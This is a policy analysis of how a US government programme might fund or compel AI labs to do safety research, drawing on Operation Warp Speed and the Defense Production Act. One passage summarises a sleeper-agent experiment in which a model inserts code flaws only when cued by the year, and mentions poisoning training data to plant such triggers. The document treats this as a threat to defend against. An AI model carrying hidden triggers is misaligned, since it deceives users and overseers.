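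With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers' agreement with each other may matter more. It was an estimated 53% before they discussed their judgements. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only the judgements they were strongly confident in, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues also dropped the close calls. Planners of an AI safety programme would therefore often have to choose between proposals on which experts disagree, whereas Warp Speed's planners could use animal data and early trials to choose between vaccines.

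Chen and colleagues found that starting their agents with a human researcher's idea did not improve the results. This probably reflects the kind of problem the agents were given, so it need not conflict with the idea that judgement is scarce. An agent that gets a reliable score every half hour or so can recover from a bad first idea. The choice of idea matters a great deal when each experiment takes weeks and the result is ambiguous.

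Researchers have also become less confident that they will soon understand how AI models work inside. Lindsey's team once aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Smith describes a similar change in Google DeepMind's equivalent team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The change makes both teams more like the applied researchers a crash programme needs, but it also means a programme could not count on a full theory.

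COVID-19 patients who recovered were direct evidence that a vaccine was possible, but good behaviour in a current AI model is weaker evidence that a much more capable one will behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

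Fixes for measured faults are perhaps about as advanced in technology readiness as mRNA vaccines were in 2019. They have worked in the laboratory and, in one early trial, on something close to a commercial product. Ways to establish that a model is trustworthy in general are much less advanced, closer to where work on anthrax was in the 1940s. A crash programme aimed at the measured faults could plausibly succeed. The broader problem needs steady funding for basic research across several approaches, and especially for research into better tests, as D'Souza and colleagues recommended for Alzheimer's disease.

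If a model passed a government test for deception, people might well trust it with things the test didn't cover. A narrow success in AI safety would therefore carry a risk that the COVID-19 vaccines did not, because people didn't expect a vaccine for one disease to protect them from others, such as measles.

### Who could set the target and check the result

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, could do part of the FDA's job. It belongs to the Commerce Department and tests advanced models. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, its rigorous evaluations have earned the trust of industry and government. But in mid-2025 it worked through voluntary agreements with the labs, and its budget was about a tenth of its British counterpart's.

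The UK AI Security Institute started with about £100 million. It runs demanding tests on the newest models, and its staff also study how to do alignment research reliably, as the paper by Bowkis and colleagues shows. The institute would be a natural partner for an American programme and a useful check on it, since the two would answer to different politicians.

Either institute could set narrow targets and keep a secret set of tests for each. That alone would improve on the current evidence, much of which comes from Anthropic studying its own models, with other copies of Claude as monitors. It would also be wise to have one agency pay for the research and another grade it. Under Warp Speed, the FDA and the officials buying the vaccines both answered to Azar. If DARPA and the National Science Foundation funded the work, as Kraprayoon suggests, CAISI could check it, since it is in a separate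 department.

Neither institute can certify that a model is safe the way the FDA can license a vaccine. They lack the legal power, and there is no accepted test for them to apply.

Some of the more thorough tests also need full access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A government that holds copies has to protect them from foreign spies. The memo proposes a secure computing centre for this. It could be fairly small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its models in 2024. An expanded CAISI, with 80 to 150 technical staff, would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

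That is about 1% of what Warp Speed cost, but the memo allows more than 18 months for the expanded centre to reach full capacity. Warp Speed delivered its first vaccines in seven months, partly because the FDA already existed.

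## Paying AI labs to do safety research

Several writers have proposed a crash programme for AI, some citing Operation Warp Speed or the Manhattan Project as the model. Few of their plans would pay a lab to stop profitable work and do safety research instead. Some are mainly about building AI faster or protecting it from foreign governments.

### Proposals for speed and security

*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner article by the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye, is mostly about speeding up AI development. The goal would be an AI system that automates machine learning research and fits ten years of progress into one. The government would define the goal, set the tests, fund a few risky projects, coordinate compute and protect the labs from spies. Laye was certain that this would take only a year. He does not list safety research among the tasks.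 Automating AI research might make a government want a safety programme, and Laye wanted the government to bring that automation about sooner.

*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, an essay by Evan Miyazono for the Institute for Progress, is mainly about security. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers it. In a 2024 experiment that Miyazono cites, researchers trained a model to hide flaws in its code only when given a cue, such as being told that the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hostile government might plant a trigger like this by slipping documents into a model's training data.

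Miyazono proposes a $250 million pilot, run by a new office under the defence and commerce departments. Red teams would look for ways to tamper with models at the leading labs, and blue teams for ways to prevent it. The office would have fewer than 200 staff and would spend about 80% of its money on outside groups, through other transaction agreements and prizes. If the pilot worked, Congress could expand it into a programme costing billions.

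This proposal resembles Warp Speed more than most of the others, because it aims at one fairly well-defined fault. It could also help with safety, since a method that finds a planted trigger might also find a hidden goal that a model picked up by accident. But Miyazono says the labs are interested in more reliable models "as long as it doesn't hamper progress". A programme that took staff and compute away from their main work would not meet that condition.

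### Proposals for safety research

Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) proposes requiring much more of the labs. The government would compel their leaders to collaborate on safety research in a common project, while ordinary product work continued. A lab that wanted to build a somewhat more powerful model would have to disclose its plans and accept audits, and the riskiest training would take place only in government data centres cut off from the internet. Outside scientists would also get facilities for studying the inner workings of large models.

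But Hammond also wants the government to train models far more powerful than companies find worth building, so that researchers can see the dangers years in advance. He accepts that this could produce a superintelligence, but he would rather find that out under controlled conditions.

AI development has become much more expensive since he wrote. In 2023, he compared GPT-4, which had cost at most $200 million, with the Manhattan Project, which cost $24 billion in today's money. He thought several billion dollars would let the government go well beyond what companies were doing. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, about twice the cost of the Manhattan Project. A government that wants to study the most powerful models now has to rely largely on the labs' own computers.

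Two memos from the Federation of American Scientists propose plans that rely on cooperation. In the consortium that Kraprayoon proposes, the government would pay for researchers and administration. The labs would contribute compute, engineers and access to their models, and in return would get government-funded help with their own problems, early access to the results and full commercial rights. Agencies could start by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research money to this work. The other memo proposes expanding CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, so that it carries out and funds alignment research as well as running tests (Federation of American Scientists). Both plans include safety research, but neither would compensate a lab for lost business.

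In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The next month, the Institute for Progress published the report that comes closest to dealing with a warning that AI is taking over AI research. The institute proposed setting thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated research that are likely to be dangerous. If a lab crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to safer work. This could be safety research, but it could also be serving customers or building new applications, which a lab would find much easier to accept.

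The report leaves open whether the government should influence how a lab divides its resources among these uses. It recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and having philanthropists fund prizes for technology that can verify how people are using AI chips.

### What funders were paying for in 2025 and 2026

The US government was willing to spend heavily on AI, but mostly for purposes other than safety research. In July 2026, agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The mission uses AI to speed up scientific research across 278 projects. Its funding is about 500 times CAISI's annual budget in mid-2025.

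Safety research had much less money. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, puts its funding at roughly $100 million a year, which probably leaves out most of what the labs spend themselves. The labs and several philanthropists also have a joint AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*), about as much as OpenAI took in every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. *Preparing for Launch* cites Warp Speed as a precedent for "defensive acceleration", in which a government speeds up a protective technology so that it arrives before the danger does.

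Private donors may soon have far more to give. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated an OpenAI security incident, runs on a $36 million grant. Stan puts the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two companies going public. If so, funding for checking AI labs will depend partly on how much investors think the labs are worth.

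Pull funding was at an earlier stage. Kraprayoon had suggested advance purchase commitments, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentioned that a group was considering an AMC for AI safety.

### Asking a company to give up profitable work

Under Warp Speed, the government paid companies to make a product they already wanted to sell, but sooner and in larger quantities. Moderna wanted factories, trials and customers, and federal money provided all three. A company that accepted the money gained an advantage over its rivals.

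An AI lab that accepted money for safety research might fall behind, because the research needs the same advanced chips and skilled researchers the lab needs to improve its products. Economists call the value of a resource's best alternative use its opportunity cost. The opportunity cost of lending chips to safety researchers is almost zero if the chips are idle, but high if the lab could use every chip to train a new model or serve a customer.

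Few chips were idle in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the biggest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year, and that even this would not meet demand. An OpenAI spokesman had made the same point to the Wall Street Journal the year before, as quoted in Fortune (2025).

Making vaccines also displaced other work. Pfizer moved production of some older medicines to outside manufacturers to make room, and Catalent stopped filling vials of an eye drug. But those were side businesses, and the vaccine was worth billions. An AI lab would be giving up some of its main business for research that might earn nothing. The vaccine companies also kept producing after their first contracts ended because people still wanted vaccines, whereas a lab would have a strong reason to return its chips to its main business once the payments stopped.

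Labs have some reasons of their own to do safety research. Kraprayoon points out that they need secure models to win customers in regulated industries. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so by law it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). But these reasons are weakest for basic research. This is a problem because the leading labs do most of the safety research on the largest models, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*.

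Competition makes even a sympathetic lab less willing to help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI systems to improve AI systems. If so, the government would have to offer more than the price of the chips.

### What a fifth of one lab's compute would cost

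Suppose the government asked a lab to give a fifth of its compute to safety research for six months. The illustrative estimate below uses published figures for OpenAI, but nobody has proposed this arrangement to the company.

- Compute: the lab spends $50 billion a year, or $25 billion in six months. A fifth of that is $5 billion.
- Revenue: OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. At that rate, the lab earns $20 billion in six months.
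- Division of compute: a quarter serves customers and the rest goes on research. This is roughly OpenAI's split in 2024, when it spent about $1.8 billion on running models and $5 billion on research and training (Epoch AI).
- Lost sales: if the lab cuts the compute that serves customers by some percentage, its revenue falls by the same percentage.

Simply adding the $5 billion of compute to the lost revenue would be a mistake, because the lab pays for its chips either way. When it diverts chips from customers, its loss is the revenue those chips would have brought in. Chips diverted from research have no revenue to count, but the lab must have thought the research was worth at least what the chips cost, so that cost is a minimum estimate of the loss.

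| Where the lab makes the cut | Lost revenue | Value of lost research | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | None at first | At least $5 billion | At least $5 billion |
| Evenly across all its work | $4 billion | At least $3.75 billion | At least $7.75 billion |
| Customer service only | $16 billion | None | $16 billion |

The figure in the last row is so high because a fifth of all the lab's compute is four-fifths of what it uses to serve customers. A lab that could choose would probably cut research instead. That would also suit a government worried about automated AI research, because the cut would slow the work the government feared most.

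Cutting evenly would cost about $7.7 billion, or 43% of the $18 billion usually given as Warp Speed's budget. That is more than three-quarters of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and about 71% of its $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss for the quarter. Only the lost revenue would add to OpenAI's reported losses, because the company already counts the research chips as an expense. At the third-quarter rate, its six-month loss would rise from $21.8 billion to $25.8 billion.

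That is the cost for one lab. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion in revenue for the same quarter and spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If it divided its compute the same way, a fifth of it for six months would cost about $9.8 billion. Paying both companies would use nearly all of Warp Speed's $18 billion, leaving almost nothing for Google, Meta or SpaceX.

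The lost revenue could be smaller than this, because a lab would cut free accounts before it turned away paying customers. The lost research could be worth far more than it cost if the lab fell behind a rival and never caught up. The figures for how compute is divided are also out of date. If half of OpenAI's compute now serves customers, cutting research and customer use evenly would cost $6.5 billion, and cutting only customer use would cost $8 billion.

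Safety researchers also probably couldn't make good use of a fifth of a lab's compute straight away. That compute would cost $5 billion for six months, which is 50 times the $100 million that Fist and colleagues give for a whole year of safety research. Automated researchers could run enough experiments to use all of it, but people would still have to work out which results to trust. A government might do better to start with 1% and expand when the work justified it. For a lab of this size, 1% of compute for six months would cost $250 million, the same as Miyazono's entire pilot.

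### A sample contract

Even at 1%, the government would need to know what it was buying. The contract below is again only an illustration. It borrows several terms from Warp Speed and others from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which proposes safeguards for a single government-run project to build AI as capable as people. The payments are based on the full fifth of the lab's compute, divided evenly.

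| Term | What the contract would require |
|---|---|
| Compute | A fifth of the lab's chips for six months, in a separate cluster |
| Research | Four teams: fixing measured faults, building better tests, studying how models work inside, and monitoring AI agents |
| Regular payments | About $1.1 billion a month, covering 85% of the lab's costs |
| Bonus | Up to $2.3 billion if the lab's methods pass the final tests |
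| Milestones | A plan and starting scores after one month, a decision on whether to continue each team after three, and final tests after six |
| Verification | CAISI runs secret tests, with two attempts allowed for each method |
| Publication | Methods and failed experiments within 60 days, unless CAISI agrees that a result is dangerous |
| Observers | Officials who work at the lab and can see what the cluster is running |
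| Cancellation | The government pays for work done; payments stop automatically if the lab fails an inspection |

The bonus has to be larger than the 15% of costs left uncovered, because the lab might fail. The C/p rule for vaccine prizes divides the cost by the probability of success, so a lab with a 50% chance of success would need a bonus of about $2.3 billion to justify about $1.16 billion in uncovered costs. Test scores alone would be a fair basis for paying only the team that fixes measured faults. Outside experts would need to judge the other teams' work.

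Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each line of research because nobody knows which will succeed, and would let teams merge if one line looked especially promising. As with the vaccine candidates, the teams would need to rely on different assumptions, so that one mistake could not make them all fail.

Publication matters more than it did for vaccines. Pfizer could protect anyone who took its vaccine while keeping its methods secret, but a safety method that only one lab can use does nothing about a dangerous model at another. Kraprayoon's terms would leave the lab with full commercial rights and give the government rights only for its own purposes, which might not include use by a competitor. The contract should therefore require the lab to license its safety methods to other AI developers at little or no charge. Kraprayoon also suggests a shared pool of patents that companies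 can use under one agreement, which might achieve much the same.

Observers would serve the same purpose as Warp Speed's "person in plant". Without them, a lab could run ordinary product work on the cluster and call it safety research. The two overlap, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. The labs may accept observers more readily than other terms. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will take embedded evaluators even if its rivals don't.

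Observers can still miss what employees know. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving technical staff a protected way to raise objections through a representative, so that they could stay anonymous. The automatic stop on payments is a lesson from Emergent, which officials kept paying despite bad inspection reports.

### Whether the money would replace the labs' own spending

A lab that already does safety research might take the government's money, cut its own safety budget and spend the savings on more powerful models. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and already gives 5 to safety research. If the government pays for a total of 20, a quarter of the money funds work the lab would have done anyway.

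The contract should pay only for safety compute above a baseline, and that baseline should be a share of the lab's total compute. Paying for just the extra 15 units would help, but AI labs are growing so quickly that a fixed baseline of 5 would soon be out of date. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year. At that rate, the lab might have 300 units after a year and give 15 of them to safety without any contract. If the baseline were still 5, the contract would pay for 10 units that the lab was going to provide anyway. The share should be measured over a period before negotiations began, so that the lab couldn't cut its safety work first to earn more later.

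The money itself is a smaller worry if it only covers the lab's losses, since the lab then ends up no richer than it would have been. But the government is quite likely to overpay, because only the lab knows what its chips would otherwise have earned. With an extra $2 billion, the lab could buy another two weeks of compute at OpenAI's 2026 rate of spending.

Displacement could also hurt research outside the labs. Hammond worried about crowding out independent groups such as Redwood Research, and would give them a large say in the programme or hire them to run it. The sample contract would pay one lab about $36 million a day, as much as Redwood's whole grant. A lab with that much to spend could easily hire away the few people able to check its work.

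Funding universities and non-profits would largely avoid the problem, and they have fewer commercial reasons to neglect basic research. But they can't study the most capable models without the labs' help, so a sensible programme would probably pay outsiders to do much of the research and pay the labs mainly for compute, access and engineering help.

### Whether the results would speed up AI

Safety research can also make AI more capable. If a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, people have a better chance of controlling powerful systems, but labs can also train systems they couldn't otherwise supervise. An AI agent good at running safety experiments will probably be good at running other AI experiments too. The Federation of American Scientists, which supports this research, also promotes its commercial benefits, saying that more reliable tools would lead more people to adopt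 AI.

The size of the effect matters because the contract would also slow the lab down. If progress depends on research compute, giving up a fifth of it for six months would set the lab back 1.2 months. If the safety results then made the rest of its research 10% faster, the lab would make up the lost time in a year and be ahead after that, but catching up would take ten years if they made it only 1% faster.

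A government could reduce the risk by choosing its projects carefully. Secret tests and tools for monitoring AI agents seem unlikely to make models much more capable, but better training methods easily could. The government could also delay publishing results that were mainly useful for building stronger models, though this would keep some safety methods from other labs that needed them.

Some acceleration may be acceptable. If a discovery brings powerful AI forward by a month but brings the means of controlling it forward by a year, people are probably safer. The objection is much stronger against Hammond's proposal to build models beyond the commercial frontier, because a mistake there could create the danger the project was meant to study.

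Rivals could also use the six months to overtake a lab that signed alone. The government could address this by making each contract take effect only when all the leading labs had signed. Some labs might agree to such terms, since Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development, according to the August report from the Institute for Progress. But any one lab could block the deal by refusing to sign, or hold out for a higher price.

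## Compelling AI labs by law

A lab could refuse any contract it was offered, and a government facing a short deadline might then try to compel it. Operation Warp Speed offers little guidance on compulsion because the vaccine companies generally wanted the priority ratings they got under the Defense Production Act. Officials would, by contrast, be using the law against an AI lab that did not want to do safety research.

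In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against an AI lab to get two safety restrictions removed.

### Three powers in one Act

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between powers of very different strength. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, wrote it the day after the threat.

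- Priority for existing services: a lab would have to serve the government first, with the same product that other customers get. Agencies already buy software and IT services this way.
- Compelled contracts and allocation: the president can require a capable company to accept and perform a contract. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires.
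- Information demands: officials can make companies report on their work. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used this power to require reports on AI training, model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Trump later rescinded the order.

Allocation is the most far-reaching of these powers. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that officials have barely used it since, though both the Trump and Biden administrations redirected some medical supplies during the pandemic.

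Federal rules provide for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future government orders. An allotment caps how much of a resource can go to a particular use. A directive requires a company to do something or not to do it. For AI, a set-aside might reserve 5% of a cloud company's chips for safety projects, and an allotment might limit the share that labs could use for automated AI research.

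The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs in other ways would seriously disrupt civilian supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). He could easily defend that finding for AI chips, which were scarce in 2026, but the test is harder to apply to research, which isn't a material that civilian buyers compete for.

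Demanding information burdens a lab the least, but a safety programme might need to do it first. Officials could not apply the Institute for Progress' thresholds for automated AI research unless labs reported what they were doing. Biden's order would help officials demand those reports, because it makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all.

### The threat against Anthropic

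*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the defence department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

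The department had worked with Anthropic on these terms. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

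The dispute came to a head within a few weeks:

- 9 January 2026: Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.
- 24 February: Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.
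- 26 February: Amodei publicly refused.
- 27 February, 3:47 p.m.: Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, 73 minutes before the deadline.
- 27 February to 3 March: Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile. Using the Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national defence, while the designation implied that Anthropic was a danger to it. Even after the designation, the department kept negotiating with Anthropic and told it "we are very close here".

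Hegseth did not invoke the Act, so the lawsuits that followed did not settle whether the government can use it to force a lab to change its terms or model.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, and Anthropic (2026) challenged the designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a fair process beforehand, and had broken the statute it relied on. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

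A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained AI models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, he considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Anthropic was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

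The rulings left Anthropic shut out of military contracts, but Lin had blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Washington ruling suggests that judges may defer to officials about the risks of AI, whether they want more safeguards or fewer. However, that ruling concerned what the military may refuse to buy, and forcing a company to work goes much further.

### Whether a lab must supply what it does not sell

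Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe the Act can require a company to accept a contract for something it doesn't ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to say so clearly and did not.

The Commerce Department's rules partly support Baker. Like the health department's rules for vaccine orders, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c) lets a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or one from a buyer who won't meet the company's usual terms of sale. But Commerce can direct the company to accept such an order anyway. If it did, a court would have to decide whether the Act itself allows that.

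A court might then apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim vast power under an ambiguous law. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Congress clearly meant the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct industry, so the doctrine would not defeat every order. But the government's case gets weaker the more its demands differ from buying an existing product sooner.

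In Anthropic's case, the government could argue that Claude without the contractual restrictions was the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it offered nobody a version without them. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

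An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could respond that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The FBI was relying on a general statute about court orders, and the Defense Production Act gives the government a stronger legal basis. But judges might still be reluctant to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

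Forced retraining also raises a free speech problem. If choosing how to train a model is an editorial decision, somewhat like a newspaper choosing its articles, then an order to retrain it makes the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

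### Ordering cloud compute

An order for computing power would be the easiest to defend. If CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, wanted chips for a public safety project, it could place a rated order with a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. The company already rents out chips, so it could not refuse on the grounds that it doesn't supply them. If it had too few, other customers would have to wait.

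The delay to others would be small if CAISI wanted only the equivalent of 1% of OpenAI's compute. But the government would still have to pay for the chips, and six months' use would cost about 25 times CAISI's annual budget in mid-2025. An ordinary DO rating also wouldn't put the project ahead of military cloud orders with the same rating.

CAISI would need to order raw compute from a company that sells it, because a lab that sells only access to its models could reject the order as a service it doesn't perform. Researchers could use the compute to study openly available models, and a priority order to a lab would get them faster access to the models it has released. But they would still lack its unreleased models, which they would probably most want to test.

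### Ordering a lab to do safety research

Suppose officials order a lab to test its newest model for deception and to develop a training method that reduces it. The leading labs already do this kind of research, but mainly for themselves, so a lab could argue that the research is not a service it performs for customers. The health department has an exception for goods that a company makes only for its own use and hasn't recently sold, which would fit internal safety research fairly well.

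Officials would probably do better to order only the tests. Testing an existing model doesn't change it, whereas a new training method produces a different model and so raises the same objections as forced retraining. A rated order also needs a specific delivery date. A lab could agree to run 50 named tests by 1 March, but nobody can sensibly set a date for discovering how to make a model trustworthy.

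Even if the order survived in court, the research might be poor. Officials could not make particular scientists do the work, and anyone who objected could resign. A resentful lab could assign its least experienced staff and deliver only what the order required. The Act's penalties give a lab a reason to comply, but no reason to look for faults that officials hadn't thought of. A well-designed bonus might give it a reason to look for them.

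Ordering a lab to publish conclusions could lead to another free speech dispute, since the lab might disagree with them. Officials could avoid much of this risk by collecting the raw results and publishing their own analysis.

### Ordering a lab to stop

If officials feared that AI systems were taking over AI research, they might care more about stopping that research than about adding safety work. The priority power would not let them stop it directly, because it makes a company delay other work only as much as is needed to fill the government's order.

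Officials could try to crowd out the research by ordering all the compute it uses. If three-quarters of OpenAI's compute goes to research, as in the earlier estimate, six months of that compute would cost about $18.75 billion. That is slightly more than the usual figure for Warp Speed's budget, and it would cover only one lab. The order would also probably break the rule against using ratings to buy more than the buyer needs.

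Allocation fits better, because an allotment could cap the chips available for automated research and a directive could bar a lab from doing it. Korean War rationing also kept companies from making things they wanted to make. But the government restricted civilian use of copper because the military needed it. If the government stopped AI research because it was dangerous, the chips might sit idle, and a judge could reasonably question whether the restriction had anything to do with defence production.

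The government could answer that the power covers whatever promotes national defence, and that stopping a dangerous technology does so. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on a very broad reading of a 1950 law that Congress wrote with factories in mind. By Rozenshtein's reasoning, a halt would be the hardest of these orders to defend, because the government would be claiming enormous economic power without clear permission from Congress.

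The order might also not last long. Rozenshtein expects that a lab would obey under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. Briefly suspending the government's order would do little harm to a six-month research contract, but it could defeat the purpose of an emergency halt.

### An Act that keeps expiring

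Most of the Act's powers end on a fixed date unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved the date to 11 December 2026. The Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

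The Act was therefore in force on 5 December 2026 and due to expire six days later. Officials were still using it in October, when the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reported that Congress had still not settled its spending for 2027 in late November, so another short extension was quite possible.

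The stopgap law also generally stops agencies from using its money to start activities that had no funding in 2026. Until Congress passed a full budget or made an exception, a new safety programme would have to fit within existing work, such as CAISI's testing.

A longer renewal was already before Congress. In March, five House members from both parties introduced the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service found no Senate version by mid-August. Warren Davidson, one of the House bill's sponsors, also proposed adding it to the annual defence bill through the *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

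The bill would let the president use the priority powers only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Current law has no such limit. The change might not delay a determined president much, since he can declare a national emergency himself. But he would have to justify the order as a response to that emergency, and courts and Congress could examine his justification.

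The bill would also make it easier to pay companies. The Act lets the government subsidise production and promise purchases to fill a shortage, but above $50 million this normally needs an act of Congress. The secure testing centre that the Federation of American Scientists proposed would cost at least $155 million to set up. If the centre qualified for this funding, the bill would let officials pay for it without a separate act of Congress, though they would have to notify the relevant committees of spending above $100 million.

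### Other ways to put pressure on labs

The government has since acted against Anthropic much faster than a dispute over the Defense Production Act would probably allow. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. The episode shows that officials can quickly take a model away from its users, but the controls did not require Anthropic to move any staff or compute to safety research.

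An executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which describes these events, concludes that the government had in practice created a licensing system. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information (2026), so outsiders could not tell what a lab had to do to pass.

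The government came closer to asking for safety work in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. This is quick for a change inside six companies, but a company can set up a safety team without giving it much compute, and it can break a voluntary commitment more easily than a law. The commitments may be less voluntary than they look, though, since the government had forced one of the signatories to withdraw its models three months earlier.

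Congress could give officials clearer powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. None had become law by 4 December.

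The table compares these options with the Defense Production Act. The entries for the Act are estimates, because nobody has tried these orders on an AI lab.

| Lever | Likely speed | Effect on safety research | Effect on other AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order for compute | Days or weeks | Gives researchers chips | Delays some customers |
| Order for specified research | Weeks, or much longer if a lab sues | Requires the listed work | Takes some staff and compute |
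| Allocation order to halt research | Days, but a court could suspend it as quickly | None directly | Could stop it |
| Export controls | Days | None directly | Can remove a model from use |
| White House Accord | About three months | Creates safety teams and audits | Little directly |
| SAFE AI Act | Up to 18 months after it became law, for most measures | Puts evaluators inside labs | Could limit its pace |

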